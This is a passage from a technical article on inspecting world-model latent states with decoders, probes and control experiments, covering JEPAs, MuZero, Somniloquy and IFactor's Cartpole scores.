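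If those latents contain nothing about the boxes, a decoder trained on them should still draw the boxes as they look in the average frame, with soft edges where each one wobbles. A viewer who doesn't compare the output with the average frame could easily conclude that the latents encode the boxes. However, linear probes can miss information stored in a nonlinear form, so an R² of 0.00 does not quite prove that the latents contain nothing about the boxes.

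### Details that the decoder fails to draw

A blurred or missing object can mean that the part of the state being decoded doesn't encode it, or that the decoder was too small or trained too briefly. *Normalizing Flows are Capable World Models* (2026) compares three frozen world models by training decoders on images from LIBERO, a collection of robot tasks. For LeWM and SMWM, 12-layer decoders produced poor pictures, and 24-layer decoders still left parts of the robot and the objects distorted or blurred. Under the same protocol, the decoder for the paper's own model reproduced the gripper, a mug and a plate more faithfully.

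The paper concludes that fine details are "less accessible" in the other two models. The wording is suitably cautious, because the details might be missing from the latents or might be there in a form that 24 layers and 100 epochs of training could not extract. The third model's better pictures make a general fault in the training procedure less likely, but they can't be used to determine whether the details are missing or only hard to extract.

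The amount of training needed can also differ between environments. *H-JEPA* trained its probes and decoders for 25 epochs in most environments but for 60 in one with distractors.

A busy background makes small objects especially hard to learn. Take the ball that covers 27 of an image's 12,288 values and differs from its surroundings by $c$ in each. Suppose that the part encodes the ball but not the video playing behind it, and that the decoder's typical error on each background value is $0.5c$. The background then contributes a squared error of

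$$12{,}261 \times 0.25c^2 \approx 3{,}065c^2,$$

while leaving out the ball adds $27c^2$. Drawing the ball perfectly would lower the total by less than 1 per cent. The best possible decoder would still draw it, since no decoder can remove the error on the background. In practice, though, the loss can easily vary by more than 1 per cent from one batch of images to the next, so a researcher watching the curve may stop training before the ball appears. Measuring the error separately in the region around the ball avoids this mistake.

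### Information that two variables hold only together

Latent traversal can miss a redundant copy that a retrained decoder finds. The reverse can happen too. Let $x$ be the sideways position of the car ahead relative to the agent's own car, which is how the camera shows it. Let $n$ be the agent's own position on the road. Suppose that $x$ and $n$ are independent, with variance 1, and that the state stores the road positions of the two cars:

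$$u = x + n, \qquad v = n, \qquad u - v = x.$$

Together, $u$ and $v$ give $x$ exactly. The best prediction from $u$ alone is $u/2$, which explains half the variance of $x$. Because $v$ is independent of $x$, a decoder retrained on $v$ alone draws the car ahead as the same blurred average in every frame. But the shared decoder receives both variables and draws the car at $u - v$, so raising $v$ by one unit moves the car one unit in the opposite direction.

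| What $v$ stores | Traversing $v$ with the shared decoder | Decoder retrained on $v$ alone |
|---|---|---|
| A noisy copy of $x$, while $u$ stores $x$ exactly | the car stays still | draws the car, with some blur |
| The agent's own position, while $u$ stores $x + n$ | the car moves | draws only the average |

Neither method can therefore replace the other.

Statisticians call a variable like $v$ a suppressor. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) defines suppressors as features that improve predictions without being predictive themselves. In its medical example, the prevalence of a disease is related to blood pressure but not to age. Normal blood pressure rises with age, so a model may need a patient's age to judge whether a reading is high. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) traces the term to work by Horst and colleagues in 1941.

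This literature treats credit given to a suppressor as an error. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) uses the same equations as above and points out that the weights of 1 and −1 make both variables look equally important, although the second contains no information about the signal. That objection is sound when asking what $v$ contains, but the traversal is a better test of whether a policy can do without $v$, because a driver who loses track of their own position can no longer tell exactly how far to the side the car ahead is.

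Comparing a decoder trained on $u$ with one trained on both variables, as with IFactor's parts, does detect what $v$ contributes. Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, make the same comparison with probes of language models. One probe takes a baseline $B$ together with the representation $\phi$ under study, the other takes the baseline with zeros in place of $\phi$, and the difference between their scores measures what $\phi$ adds:

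$$\text{Perf}([B;\,\phi]) - \text{Perf}([B;\,0]).$$

With $u$ as the baseline $B$ and $v$ as the representation $\phi$, the R² rises from ½ to 1, so $v$ adds ½. Scoring each variable separately and subtracting would give $0 - ½ = -½$, which makes $v$ look worse than useless. The zeros keep the input the same size, so both probes can have the same architecture. This also works for image decoders.

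The correction changed a result about RoBERTa, a language model. Information about parts of speech (whether a word is a noun, a verb and so on) had seemed to fade in the later layers. Hewitt and colleagues found that only the information available from the word by itself faded, while information from the context persisted into deeper layers.

### Six controls

No single control catches all of these errors.

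| Control | What the researcher does | Error it can expose |
|---|---|---|
| Average image | predicts the mean training frame for every test frame | taking an unchanging scene for content of the part |
| Shuffled latents | pairs each image with the latents of another frame and retrains the decoder | leaks between training and test data; pictures that depend only on the time step |
| Untrained encoder | trains a decoder on latents from an encoder with random weights | crediting training with what any encoder would keep |
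| Held-out episodes | tests on whole episodes that the decoder never received | memorised frames |
| Several decoder sizes | repeats the training with smaller and larger decoders | blaming the latents for a weak decoder |
| Broken correlation | uses data in which two properties vary independently | reading one property off another |

A natural baseline for the decoder's error is the error from always predicting the dataset's average image. *LePlanner* reports that one of its decoders is 3.7 times better than this baseline, but warns that this is not enough to treat blur in the decoded images as evidence about the model. The comparison should also exclude static parts of the scene, which both predictions get right.

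Completely random shuffling should make the decoder output the average image. If it still does better than the average image on the test episodes, something is wrong with the experiment. *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models* (Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider, 2026) measures probe error relative to a shuffled control. In most conditions, position error was 0 to 7 per cent of the control's error, and velocity error was 3 to 22 per cent.

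If every episode starts with the robot arm at rest, a decoder can draw a plausible arm from a part of the state that stores only the time since the start. A researcher can test for this by shuffling latents only between frames at the same time step in different episodes. A decoder retrained on the shuffled latents then draws the average frame for each time step, and anything the original decoder does better must come from information beyond the time.

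*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) applies this idea to a language model's internal states, where a state's position in the chain of reasoning already helps predict success. It shuffles labels only among states at the same position. All 50 probes in its main analysis outperformed this control, so position alone does not explain their performance.

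An untrained encoder is a surprisingly strong baseline. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, probed ELMo, a language model, for parts of speech. A linear probe reached 97.2 per cent accuracy on ELMo's first layer, 96.6 per cent on its second, and 96.3 per cent on an untrained network that received the same word embeddings. An image encoder with random weights may likewise preserve much of the image.

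That does not make the information less available to the policy, so this control matters only for claims about what training achieved. For a divided state like IFactor's, it is most useful for showing what training removed from each part. If a decoder draws the agent well from random latents of the same size but badly from the trained irrelevant parts, training has probably removed information about the agent from those parts.

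Suppose that a researcher breaks the correlation in the Cartpole example by resetting the simulator to many states in which position and angle are independent, but keeps the decoder that learned to draw the pole at $0.9c$. The decoder's expected error is now $1 + 0.81 = 1.81$, so its R² falls from 0.81 to −0.81, which is worse than always drawing the pole upright. If the researcher retrains the decoder on the new data, its R² becomes 0. If the part does contain the exact angle, the retrained decoder still reaches an R² of 1.

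Retraining the decoder gives the fairer test, because the old decoder may have relied on the cart even though the part also contained a rough copy of the angle. But retraining the decoder on new data doesn't change what the encoder learned from the old data. *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?* reports that, on Reacher, the latents could match the true variables when random exploration covered the states evenly, but not when the recordings came from a goal-directed policy. An encoder that learned only from correlated recordings may have merged the cart and the pole into one variable, and may work poorly on frames that don't fit the correlation.

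### How strong should the decoder be?

A stronger decoder misses less of the information in the state, but it also computes more of the answer itself. Language researchers have argued over the same trade-off for probes. Hewitt and Liang measured it with control tasks, in which they gave every distinct word a random part-of-speech label, so "dog" might always be labelled a verb. Since these labels have no linguistic meaning, a probe can succeed only by recognising each word and memorising its label. They define selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

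| Probe on ELMo's first layer | Real labels | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The larger network scored 0.1 points higher on the real task and 21.6 points higher on the random one. Hewitt and Liang therefore recommend selective probes, usually linear or very small ones, but they found that some information about sentence structure required a nonlinear probe.

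In *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) reject this advice. They argue that if probing is meant to estimate mutual information, every probe gives a lower bound, so researchers should use the one that performs best, however complex it is. They also argue that because processing cannot add information, the internal states of BERT, another language model, can't contain more information about grammar than the sentence itself. They contain exactly as much if different sentences always give different states. On this view, the amount of information in BERT is hardly worth measuring, and researchers instead need a definition of how easy it is to extract.

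Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, offer one. An encrypted message contains the sender's plans, but only someone who can decrypt it can use them. They therefore first fix a family $\mathcal V$ of allowed predictors, and define information as the improvement that the best member of the family gets from the input. For latents $S$ and an image $o$,

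$$
\begin{aligned}
H_{\mathcal V}(o \mid S) &= \inf_{f \in \mathcal V}\, \mathbb{E}\big[-\ln f[S](o)\big]\\
I_{\mathcal V}(S \to o) &= H_{\mathcal V}(o \mid \varnothing) - H_{\mathcal V}(o \mid S),
\end{aligned}
$$

where $\varnothing$ means that the predictor gets no input. If $\mathcal V$ contains all possible predictors, this is mutual information. If it contains only linear predictors with Gaussian errors, it is R² up to a scale factor. For image decoders with a fixed variance $\sigma^2$ per pixel value, it becomes

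$$I_{\mathcal V}(S \to o) = \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|o - \bar o\|^2 - \min_{D}\, \mathbb{E}\,\|o - D(S)\|^2}{2\sigma^2},$$

where $\bar o$ is the average image and $D$ ranges over the decoders in the family. Comparing a decoder with the average image therefore measures usable information directly. The result can exceed the mutual information, as it did for the ball on the left or the right, where one bit (0.69 nats) was worth 6.75 nats to a Gaussian decoder.

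Other proposals change how probes are scored. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) counts the bits needed to transmit both the labels and the probe, so a more complicated probe scores better only if it saves more bits on the labels than it adds. *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing* (2021) limits how much data the probe can learn from.

*Probing via Prompting* (2022) criticises selectivity as a measure, questioning the assumption that success on random labels must come from the probe alone. Its method reached 74.48 per cent on a control task, which would make it the least selective probe in the comparison, but the paper's other tests suggested the opposite.

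Unlike BERT's representations, a world model's latent states lose information, because the encoder adds sampling noise and the KL term penalises unpredictable detail. It is therefore meaningful to ask whether the state contains a ball at all, and Pimentel and colleagues' advice suits that question well. Before claiming that an irrelevant part of the state does not contain the agent's movement, a researcher should try the strongest decoder that still works on held-out episodes, because a small decoder's failure is weak evidence that the information is missing.

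Testing whether a policy could use the information requires a decoder of more comparable capacity, for example a probe about as large as the policy network. If only a 24-layer decoder can extract an object's position, a policy with a few layers may not be able to use it.

Claiming that the model stores position in its own variable requires an even simpler test. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider passed the true state of Cartpole through an invertible nonlinear mixture. Nonlinear probes still recovered the full state, with an R² of 1, but linear probes did poorly. *DSReg* (2026) likewise notes that a representation can contain the full state even when each physical factor is buried in a dense mixture. Image decoders can't show whether position has its own variable, because the image is a nonlinear function of position. Even with exact coordinates as input, a decoder needs nonlinear layers to draw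 a ball in the right place.

### Masks and sentences as outputs

In a simulator, a decoder can predict an object mask instead of colours. The mask labels each pixel as ball, robot or background. All frames of a background video then have the same label, so the decoder no longer incurs a large error for failing to predict the video.

Small objects remain a problem, because a ball of 3 by 3 pixels covers only 9 of 4,096. The usual remedy is to give ball pixels more weight in the loss, but this changes what the picture means. If a pixel belongs to the ball with probability $p$ and the weight is $w$, the best output is

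$$q = \frac{wp}{wp + 1 - p}.$$

$w$ has to be about 454 to give the ball and the background equal total weight. If the ball is equally likely to be in any of twenty places, the decoder then assigns a 96 per cent probability to each of them. Solving the formula for $p$ recovers the true probability of 5 per cent. Masks also don't prevent the decoder from relying on correlations, since it can use the cart's position to label the pole's pixels just as easily as to colour them.

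Decoding latent states into language is more ambitious. *Translating Latent State World Model Representations into Natural Language* (Barker and Leonetti, 2026) presents Somniloquy, which adds a translator to DreamerV3. The translator is a transformer that takes a sequence of latent states, 16 in the main tests, and describes what the agent does and what happens as a result. Because its input is a sequence, it can describe events and movement, which a still image can't show. A hand-written program called the narrator uses the simulator's true state to produce the correct descriptions for training.

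By default, the translation loss also trains the world model, so the latents come to hold what the narrator mentions. Barker and Leonetti also tried a version that blocks the translation gradients from reaching the world model, which is closer to a retrained decoder, and it translated about equally well. Even in that version, the translator learns while the world model is still changing. They mention concurrent work by Wu and colleagues, who instead freeze a Dreamer model and adapt a large vision-language model to translate its latents.

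To test a translation, Barker and Leonetti let the agent carry out the plan, then compared the translation with the narrator's account of what happened. They scored the match with BLEU-4, which counts shared words and phrases of up to four words and runs from 0 to 1. Scores were consistently high in Crafter, a two-dimensional survival game, and good but more variable in AI2THOR, a simulated home.

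BLEU-4 is lenient about some serious mistakes, however. If a ten-word sentence should end in "left" but ends in "right", its score is still

$$\Big(\tfrac{9}{10}\cdot\tfrac{8}{9}\cdot\tfrac{7}{8}\cdot\tfrac{6}{7}\Big)^{1/4} \approx 0.88.$$

Correlations may also have helped the decoder in Crafter, because the map stayed the same in all episodes of a training run. A decoder that can infer the agent's location from the latent state could reconstruct nearby trees it had memorized, even if the latent state did not encode trees. Testing on new maps would reveal this, provided that the world model itself works on them.

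In an environment with teleporters that send the agent to random places, a single plan cannot match every outcome. Barker and Leonetti therefore translated 30 imagined plans from each starting state and compared each outcome's frequency with its true probability. The frequencies matched only roughly, and Barker and Leonetti could not tell whether the world model or the translator was responsible for the mismatch. They acknowledge that all their tests have this limitation, because a translation can describe the plan correctly and still look wrong if the world model predicted the wrong future.

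One way to separate these errors is to translate the latent states that the encoder produces from real frames while the agent carries out the plan. If that translation is right but the translation of the imagined plan is wrong, the error is more likely in the transition model. *Mind the Gap* (2026) makes a similar comparison using images from a world model that plans through intermediate waypoints. Its decoder drew waypoints very accurately from encoded frames and moderately less accurately from predicted latents. The paper concludes that control failures probably came from planning rather than from a complete loss of visual information. But the decoder was also trained on predicted latents, so it may have learned to correct some of the predictor's mistakes, which would make the predictions look better than they were.

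## How are world models without an image decoder inspected?

Many world models from 2025 and 2026 have no image decoder. Most of these are joint-embedding predictive architectures (JEPAs), which learn by predicting future latent states instead of future images.

### Why some models do without images

A typical example is LeWorldModel (LeWM), which compresses each camera image $o_t$ into 192 numbers. Its encoder $E$ and transition model $F$ train together, without rewards, on a loss of the form

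$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\,\big\|F(z_{\le t}, a_{\le t}) - z_{t+1}\big\|^2 + \lambda\, R(z), \qquad z_t = E(o_t).$$

With the first term alone, the encoder could output the same vector for every image, which would make the prediction always right but the latents useless. The regulariser $R$ prevents this by pushing the latents towards a normal distribution with the same spread in every direction.

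Unlike Dreamer, a JEPA has no image reconstruction loss that trains the encoder to store a background video. Its encoder can lower the prediction error by leaving out whatever the model can't predict.

However, the features that are easy to predict aren't always the ones that matter. *H-JEPA* trained LeWM on DROID, a collection of real robot videos in which the room, lighting and objects differ between episodes. The room stays the same within an episode, so it is easy to predict, while the arm is predictable only from its actions. The encoder encoded the room but not the arm, and plans made with it were no better than not moving. Adding a loss that trains the model to infer the action from two consecutive latents fixed this.

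A decoder trained on the failed latents would probably have reconstructed the room sharply but blurred the arm, and its average pixel error could still have been low.

Without a shared decoder, latent traversal can't produce images unless a researcher trains a decoder afterwards. The researcher can also search the recordings for the frame whose latent is closest to the one being inspected, and show that frame. *Latent Goal Prediction from Language for Model-Based Planning* uses a search like this to test whether predicted goals match an instruction. But the search always returns a sharp, real image, even if the latent encodes only a fraction of what the image shows.

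### An evolved encoder from 2019

The idea of training a decoder for such a model predates these JEPAs. In *Deep Neuroevolution of Recurrent and Discrete World Models*, Risi and Stanley (2019) used a genetic algorithm to train the encoder, memory and controller of a world model for a car-racing game. In each generation, the algorithm kept the best drivers and made randomly altered copies of them. It selected drivers only by their score, so the 32 latent variables were never trained to reconstruct an image.

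They then froze the best driver's encoder and trained a decoder on frames from a random policy. This decoder could reconstruct different stretches of road, but one trained the same way on a first-generation encoder, whose weights were still random, could not.

This suggests that evolution had found a way to compress useful information, as Risi and Stanley conclude. But the decoder trained for only 100 iterations, so the random latents may have encoded the road in a form that takes longer to learn to decode. Their conclusion is supported by the agent's failure to learn to drive when evolution changed only the controller and left the encoder and memory random. Risi and Stanley also point out that a low reconstruction error does not explain how the agent uses the latents.

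### The decoder of H-JEPA

*H-JEPA* stacks up to four JEPAs. The first level is LeWM, and each higher level encodes the latents of the level below and predicts twice as far ahead. To see what remains at each level, the team trained decoders on the frozen latents with squared error, as in the general retraining procedure. Each decoder draws a frame from a single latent:

1. Convert the latent into a vector of 256 numbers.
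2. Divide the image into a grid of 16 by 16 patches, and give each patch a learned vector, called a query. The queries are the same for every frame, so they represent places and not content.
3. Pass the queries through four blocks. In each block, cross-attention adds information from the latent to every query, and a small network processes the result.
4. Turn each query into the pixels of its patch with a linear layer.

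Cross-attention usually mixes several inputs, with weights that add up to 1. Here the latent is the only input, so its weight is always 1 and each block adds the same vector to all 256 queries. The patches differ only because their queries differ. The latent therefore has to encode an object's position, and the decoder has to compute whether the object is inside each patch.

The team fitted probes on the same frozen latents as the decoder. If an object fades from the decoded images at higher levels, the error of that object's probe should rise too.

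In FourRoomDistractors, the agent is a red dot and the distractor is a blue dot that moves smoothly but jumps to a random place every 35 time steps on average. A prediction spans 5 time steps at the first level and 20 at the third, so the blue dot jumps an average of 0.14 times per prediction at the first level and 0.57 times at the third. At higher levels, the blue dot faded in the decoded images and its position became harder to recover with a probe, while the red dot stayed visible and easy to locate. A generally weak decoder is unlikely to explain the fading, since the decoder still drew the red dot.

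In another environment, a four-legged robot walks through a maze, and its leg pose became less distinct in the decoded images at higher levels. The model also receives the robot's joint angles directly from its sensors, and they feed 128 of the 384 latent variables at the first level. The decoder can draw the legs from those variables, so a clear first-level picture doesn't show that the image encoder extracted the pose from the camera image.

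### How good is the decoder?

*LePlanner* gives unusually detailed figures on decoder quality. Its controller plans with a frozen LeWM. The team trained one decoder for the TwoRooms environment, where an agent has to pass through a doorway, and another for PushT, where it pushes a T-shaped block to a target pose. The controller did not use decoded images to choose actions. The team drew goal markers only on copies of the images, so they were never in the encoder's input.

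One of their measures is the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), in decibels (dB):

$$\text{PSNR} = 10 \log_{10} \frac{(\text{largest possible pixel value})^2}{\text{mean squared error}}.$$

The table also gives the PSNR calculated from each reported error, assuming pixel values run from 0 to 1. Each additional 10 dB means the squared error is ten times smaller.

| Decoder and test data | Mean squared error | Error of the average image | Improvement | PSNR of decoder | PSNR of average image |
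|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TwoRooms, held-out episodes | 0.00000597 | 0.00193 | 324 times | 52.2 dB | 27.1 dB |
| PushT, held-out frames | 0.000678 | 0.00482 | 7.1 times | 31.7 dB | 23.2 dB |
| PushT, 256 fresh frames | 0.00128 | 0.00473 | 3.7 times | 28.9 dB | 23.3 dB |

For TwoRooms, the team reports 54.8 dB on held-out episodes, slightly more than the 52.2 dB calculated here. The difference may arise because the team averaged the decibel values of individual images, which gives a higher result than converting the images' mean error to decibels.

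PSNR is hard to interpret without the average frame as a baseline. The PushT decoder's 28.9 dB is barely above the 27.1 dB achieved in TwoRooms by always guessing the average frame. Improvement over the average frame is more useful than PSNR alone. The TwoRooms decoder leaves 0.3 per cent of the pixel variance unexplained, while the PushT decoder leaves 27 per cent on fresh frames.

The first PushT test split individual frames instead of whole episodes. On fresh frames the error was almost twice as large.

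The team therefore treats a misplaced agent in a decoded TwoRooms image as evidence about the world model. In PushT, they use the decoded images only to check the rough positions of the block and the agent, because the decoder produces blurry images even when its input comes straight from the encoder.

### Decoders in the language-goal paper

*Latent Goal Prediction from Language for Model-Based Planning* introduces LAGO, a planner that turns an instruction such as "close the drawer" into a series of latent subgoals. The team trained decoders on the frozen latents of two competing models, LeWM and Temporal Straightening, to check whether the latents contained enough information about the scene. This check is useful because LeWM failed every trial on TwoRoom routes of 75 steps or more. If a decoder can draw the agent in the right place, missing position information is unlikely to be the cause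 of these failures.

The paper shows the reconstructions only as pictures, with no error values and no average image for comparison, so it is hard to say whether these decoders are closer to *LePlanner*'s decoder for TwoRooms or the one for PushT.

The same paper also shows decoded subgoals from the starting state to the final one. These show which intermediate states LAGO predicts from an instruction. A further problem is that the decoded latents come from LAGO's predictor rather than an encoder.

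### Pictures of predicted latents

A common way to decode predictions is to train a decoder on latents from real frames, then apply it unchanged to predicted latents. *V-JEPA 2* (2025) does this with latents predicted from a robot's actions. In the decoded video, the arm moves while the shelf and other untouched objects stay as they were. The decoder draws each frame separately and without random sampling. The team chose this design partly to make the decoder more useful for interpretation. A decoder that drew whole clips could hide a sudden jump between two predictions.

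However, this decoder never received a predicted latent during training. Suppose a ball rolls behind a post and comes out on the left or the right with equal probability. The encoder outputs $z = -1$ for the left and $z = 1$ for the right. A transition model trained with squared error predicts the average, $\hat z = 0$, which the encoder never outputs. The decoder might draw two faint balls, or a sharp ball in the middle, where the ball never goes.

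A decoder trained on predicted latents would learn the average of the images that follow $\hat z = 0$, which has a faint ball on each side. In symbols, the best possible decoders of the two kinds are

$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{trained on encoded frames:}\quad & D_{\text{enc}}(z) = \mathbb{E}[o \mid z]\\
\text{trained on predictions:}\quad & D_{\text{pred}}(\hat z) = \mathbb{E}[o \mid \hat z].
\end{aligned}
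$$

*Qantara* (2026) uses the second kind, and blocks the decoder's gradients so that they can't affect the world model. Its decoded predictions stay coherent for six steps, though finer details, such as the angle of the T-shaped block, drift after a few. Like the decoder in *Mind the Gap*, this decoder can learn to correct the predictor's regular mistakes and so hide them.

The training loss also affects how uncertainty looks in the decoded image. *Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* (2026) trains a decoder for V-JEPA 2's latents on absolute instead of squared error. The best value for each pixel is then the median of the possible values instead of their mean. If a ball is equally likely to be in any of twenty places, it disappears, because each pixel shows the background 95 per cent of the time. If the ball has an 80 per cent chance of being on the left, the decoder draws it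 there at full strength.

These latents are also much easier to decode than LeWM's. They represent a 256 by 256 pixel image as a 32 by 32 grid of vectors with 1,408 numbers each. That is about 1.4 million numbers for 196,608 pixel values, whereas LeWM has 192 numbers for 150,528 pixel values. A sharp decoded picture is therefore stronger evidence of selective compression in LeWM's latents than in these.

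A generative decoder can add even more of the picture itself. *RoboJEPA* (2026) uses a diffusion model, which produces images by gradually removing noise. The world model can predict five latents per second, which the decoder expands into 20 images per second. The decoder generates the movement between latents, so smooth motion in these videos is not evidence that the world model predicted it. A diffusion model also produces one plausible image where a squared-error decoder would produce an average, so an object can look sharp even if its position is uncertain.

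### Separating the two errors

A bad picture of the future can come from the prediction or from the decoder. *LePlanner* separates them with three rows of images:

1. **Actual:** the real frame $o$.
2. **Re-encoded:** the same frame after encoding and decoding, $D(E(o))$.
3. **Imagined:** the decoded prediction for that time step, $D(\hat z)$.

The total error is the sum of the two differences between neighbouring rows:

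$$o - D(\hat z) = \underbrace{\big[o - D(E(o))\big]}_{\text{encoder and decoder}} + \underbrace{\big[D(E(o)) - D(\hat z)\big]}_{\text{prediction}}.$$

The encoder may have discarded the missing detail, so the team goes slightly too far in attributing the first difference entirely to the decoder. Either way, the transition model didn't cause it.

In the TwoRooms example, the re-encoded frames closely match the real ones. The imagined frame is accurate after the first block of five actions, but then the imagined agent gets stuck at the wall while the real one passes through the doorway. The later blocks in this episode are incomplete and padded, so the jump in latent error from 0.101 to 1.85 is not a clean measure of the transition model's apparent failure. The paper's explanation that the predictor wrongly crosses walls also doesn't match this episode, where the imagined agent gets stuck at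 the wall.

In PushT, the re-encoded frames are already blurred, so blur in the imagined frames is not evidence of an error in the transition model. The pushed block's imagined pose stays close to its real pose through all five blocks of the rollout.

The same comparison helps with the robot-arm model of Hegde and colleagues. In their PushT pictures, the block's location is consistently right but its rotation is blurred, both in frames decoded from real observations and in imagined ones, so the transition model probably didn't cause the blur. In the Lift task, the grey distractor boxes are missing or in the wrong place, and the researchers believe the decoder hallucinates them. Re-encoding and decoding the real frames from the same time steps would test this. If the boxes are in the wrong place in those images too, the prediction isn't responsible.

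The three rows can't detect the imaginary ball in the middle, because the re-encoded row contains only latents that the encoder produced. To check for this, a researcher can train both kinds of decoder and apply them to the same prediction:

| Decoder trained on encoded frames | Decoder trained on predictions | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| object in the right place | object in the right place | the prediction contains the position |
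| object in the wrong place | object in the right place | the prediction contains the position, but in a shifted form |
| sharp object in an impossible place | several faint copies | the prediction averages several outcomes |
| object in the wrong place | only the average image | the prediction has lost the position |

Comparing the predicted latent with the encoded one requires no decoder, but the distance between them has no natural unit. *Reconstruction vs. Prediction Pre-Training of Discrete Video Representations for Continuous Control* (2026) therefore includes a baseline without learned transitions when it compares a JEPA with an autoencoder. The baseline errors differed between the two latent spaces, so the raw errors were not directly comparable.

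The autoencoder's decoded predictions kept much more visual detail, while the JEPA's were more accurate in some of the four trajectories shown. The paper acknowledges that the comparison is confounded because the autoencoder's decoder was trained together with its encoder, while the JEPA's decoder was trained after its encoder, for 100 epochs. Freezing both encoders and training a new decoder for each would remove this confound.

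### Decoders added to MuZero

MuZero, an agent that plays board games and Atari games, has no image decoder either. *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (2026) explains that MuZero's model predicts only the reward, policy and state values needed for planning. Unlike a JEPA, the original MuZero isn't trained to make its predicted states match the encoder's output for the next observation. A decoder trained on encoded states could therefore fail on predicted states even if they contain the same information.

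*Demystifying MuZero Planning* (2024) adds a loss that brings the two kinds of state closer together, and trains a decoder along with the model. It covers 9x9 Go, Gomoku and three Atari games. It gives the decoder's loss 25 times as much weight for the Atari games as for the board games, because the Atari images are more complex.

Training the decoder jointly can change the states it is supposed to reveal. The team therefore compared the playing strength of models with and without a decoder, but equal strength would not prove the states are the same. In *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning* (2020), adding a reconstruction loss left MuZero's performance relatively unchanged but made the model's predictions more faithful to the environment. To inspect an ordinary MuZero, a researcher would have to freeze it before training a decoder, as Risi and Stanley did with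 their evolved encoder.

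## Do the pictures agree with measurements?

Researchers have to interpret decoded images by eye. In a simulator, they can also compare the latents directly with the true values of the variables and score each part of the state. Liu and colleagues did this for IFactor. In Cartpole, the scores are less clear-cut than the traversals.

### Two regressions for each part

Let $s$ be a true part, such as the cart's position, and $\hat s$ the learned part that should match it. One regression predicts $s$ from $\hat s$. If its R² is below 1, the learned part is missing some information about $s$. The other regression predicts $\hat s$ from $s$. If its R² is below 1, the learned part contains something besides $s$.

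A few examples show why both are necessary. In them, the true variable $x$ and the noise $n$ are independent, and each follows a standard normal distribution.

| Learned part | R², true from learned | R², learned from true |
|---|---|---|
| $x^3$ | 1 | 1 |
| $x$ and $n$, as two variables | 1 | 0.5 |
| $x^2$ | 0 | 1 |
| $x + n$ | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The part that stores $x^2$ depends only on $x$, but it doesn't keep the sign of $x$, so the best guess for $x$ is always 0. The part that stores $x$ and $n$ keeps all the information about $x$, although half of its variance is unrelated to $x$.

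These values assume a regression that can fit curves, such as the kernel ridge regression Liu and colleagues used. Linear regression would give an R² of only 0.6 for $x^3$ in either direction, so R² values from different papers are comparable only if the papers used comparable regressions.

With four parts, each direction gives a grid of 16 scores. The four on the diagonal compare each learned part with its own true part, and the other twelve measure how much different parts overlap. An overlap above zero isn't necessarily a fault, because the true parts may be correlated.

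### Data made to fit the model

Liu and colleagues first tested IFactor on artificial data with 100,000 points and eight true variables, two in each of the four categories. A randomly initialised neural network turned the eight variables into an observation, which was not a camera image. Another turned the reward-relevant variables into a reward, and at every step one of five possible actions affected the controllable ones.

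The diagonal scores averaged 0.984 for predicting the learned state from the true state and 0.985 for the reverse. The largest overlap was 0.25, between the two reward-relevant parts. Some overlap there is plausible because both parts depend on the same earlier variables.

| Model | Average R², learned from true | Average R², true from learned |
|---|---|---|
| IFactor | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Denoised MDP | 0.34 | 0.37 |
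| TDRL | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| β-VAE | 0.23 | 0.26 |
| SlowVAE | 0.21 | 0.25 |
| PCL | 0.19 | 0.21 |
| FactorVAE | 0.16 | 0.19 |

Liu and colleagues generated the data to satisfy the conditions of their theorem, and IFactor's transition model has the same dependencies between variables as the process that generated the data. Denoised MDP assumes that its $x$ and $y$ evolve independently, which is false for these data. The experiment therefore shows that IFactor can recover the parts when its assumptions hold, and that Denoised MDP can fail badly when its assumptions are violated. It can't show which assumptions suit a real task better.

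The comparison is also somewhat unfair to the last five models, which never receive actions or rewards, so nothing in their training favours putting a variable in the "right" part. TDRL's diagonal average is 0.25, but one of its parts predicts another part's true variables with an R² of 0.71. Matching its four learned parts to the true ones in the most favourable order would raise the average for predicting true variables from learned ones to 0.45, which is still less than half of IFactor's score.

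### Cartpole: clean pictures, mixed scores

Liu and colleagues also scored the Cartpole model, whose traversals had separated the cart from the pole. They compared its learned variables with the true cart position, pole angle, greenness of the light, and position and angle of the distractor cartpole. In each cell below, the first number is the score for predicting the learned variables from the true ones, and the second is the score for the reverse.

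| Learned part | Cart position | Pole angle | Light | Distractor cartpole |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart part | 0.74 / 0.91 | 0.53 / 0.28 | −0.03 / −0.02 | 0.05 / −0.03 |
| Pole part | 0.55 / 0.36 | 0.80 / 0.80 | 0.00 / 0.04 | 0.05 / −0.09 |
| Light part | 0.00 / −0.04 | −0.01 / −0.02 | 0.79 / 0.79 | 0.00 / 0.00 |
| Distractor part | 0.14 / 0.29 | 0.12 / 0.47 | 0.00 / 0.00 | 0.85 / 0.93 |

The pole's angle explains 53 per cent of the variance of the cart part, and the cart's position explains 55 per cent of the variance of the pole part, but the traversals show neither relationship.

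Correlation between cart position and pole angle in the recordings accounts for some of it. If the two were independent, the shares of a learned part's variance that they explain separately could not add up to more than 1, but they add up to 1.27 for the cart part and 1.35 for the pole part.

But correlation is probably not the full explanation. Liu and colleagues also treated the two parts as one, and the scores rose to 0.93 for predicting the learned state from the true one and 0.97 for the reverse. Taken separately, the true variables explained 74 and 80 per cent of the variance in their own learned parts, an average of 77 per cent. Supplying the other variable too would have added nothing if each part depended only on its own, but it added about 16 points. Each part therefore seems to contain some information about the other variable, or about a quantity tied to it, such as the cart's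 speed.

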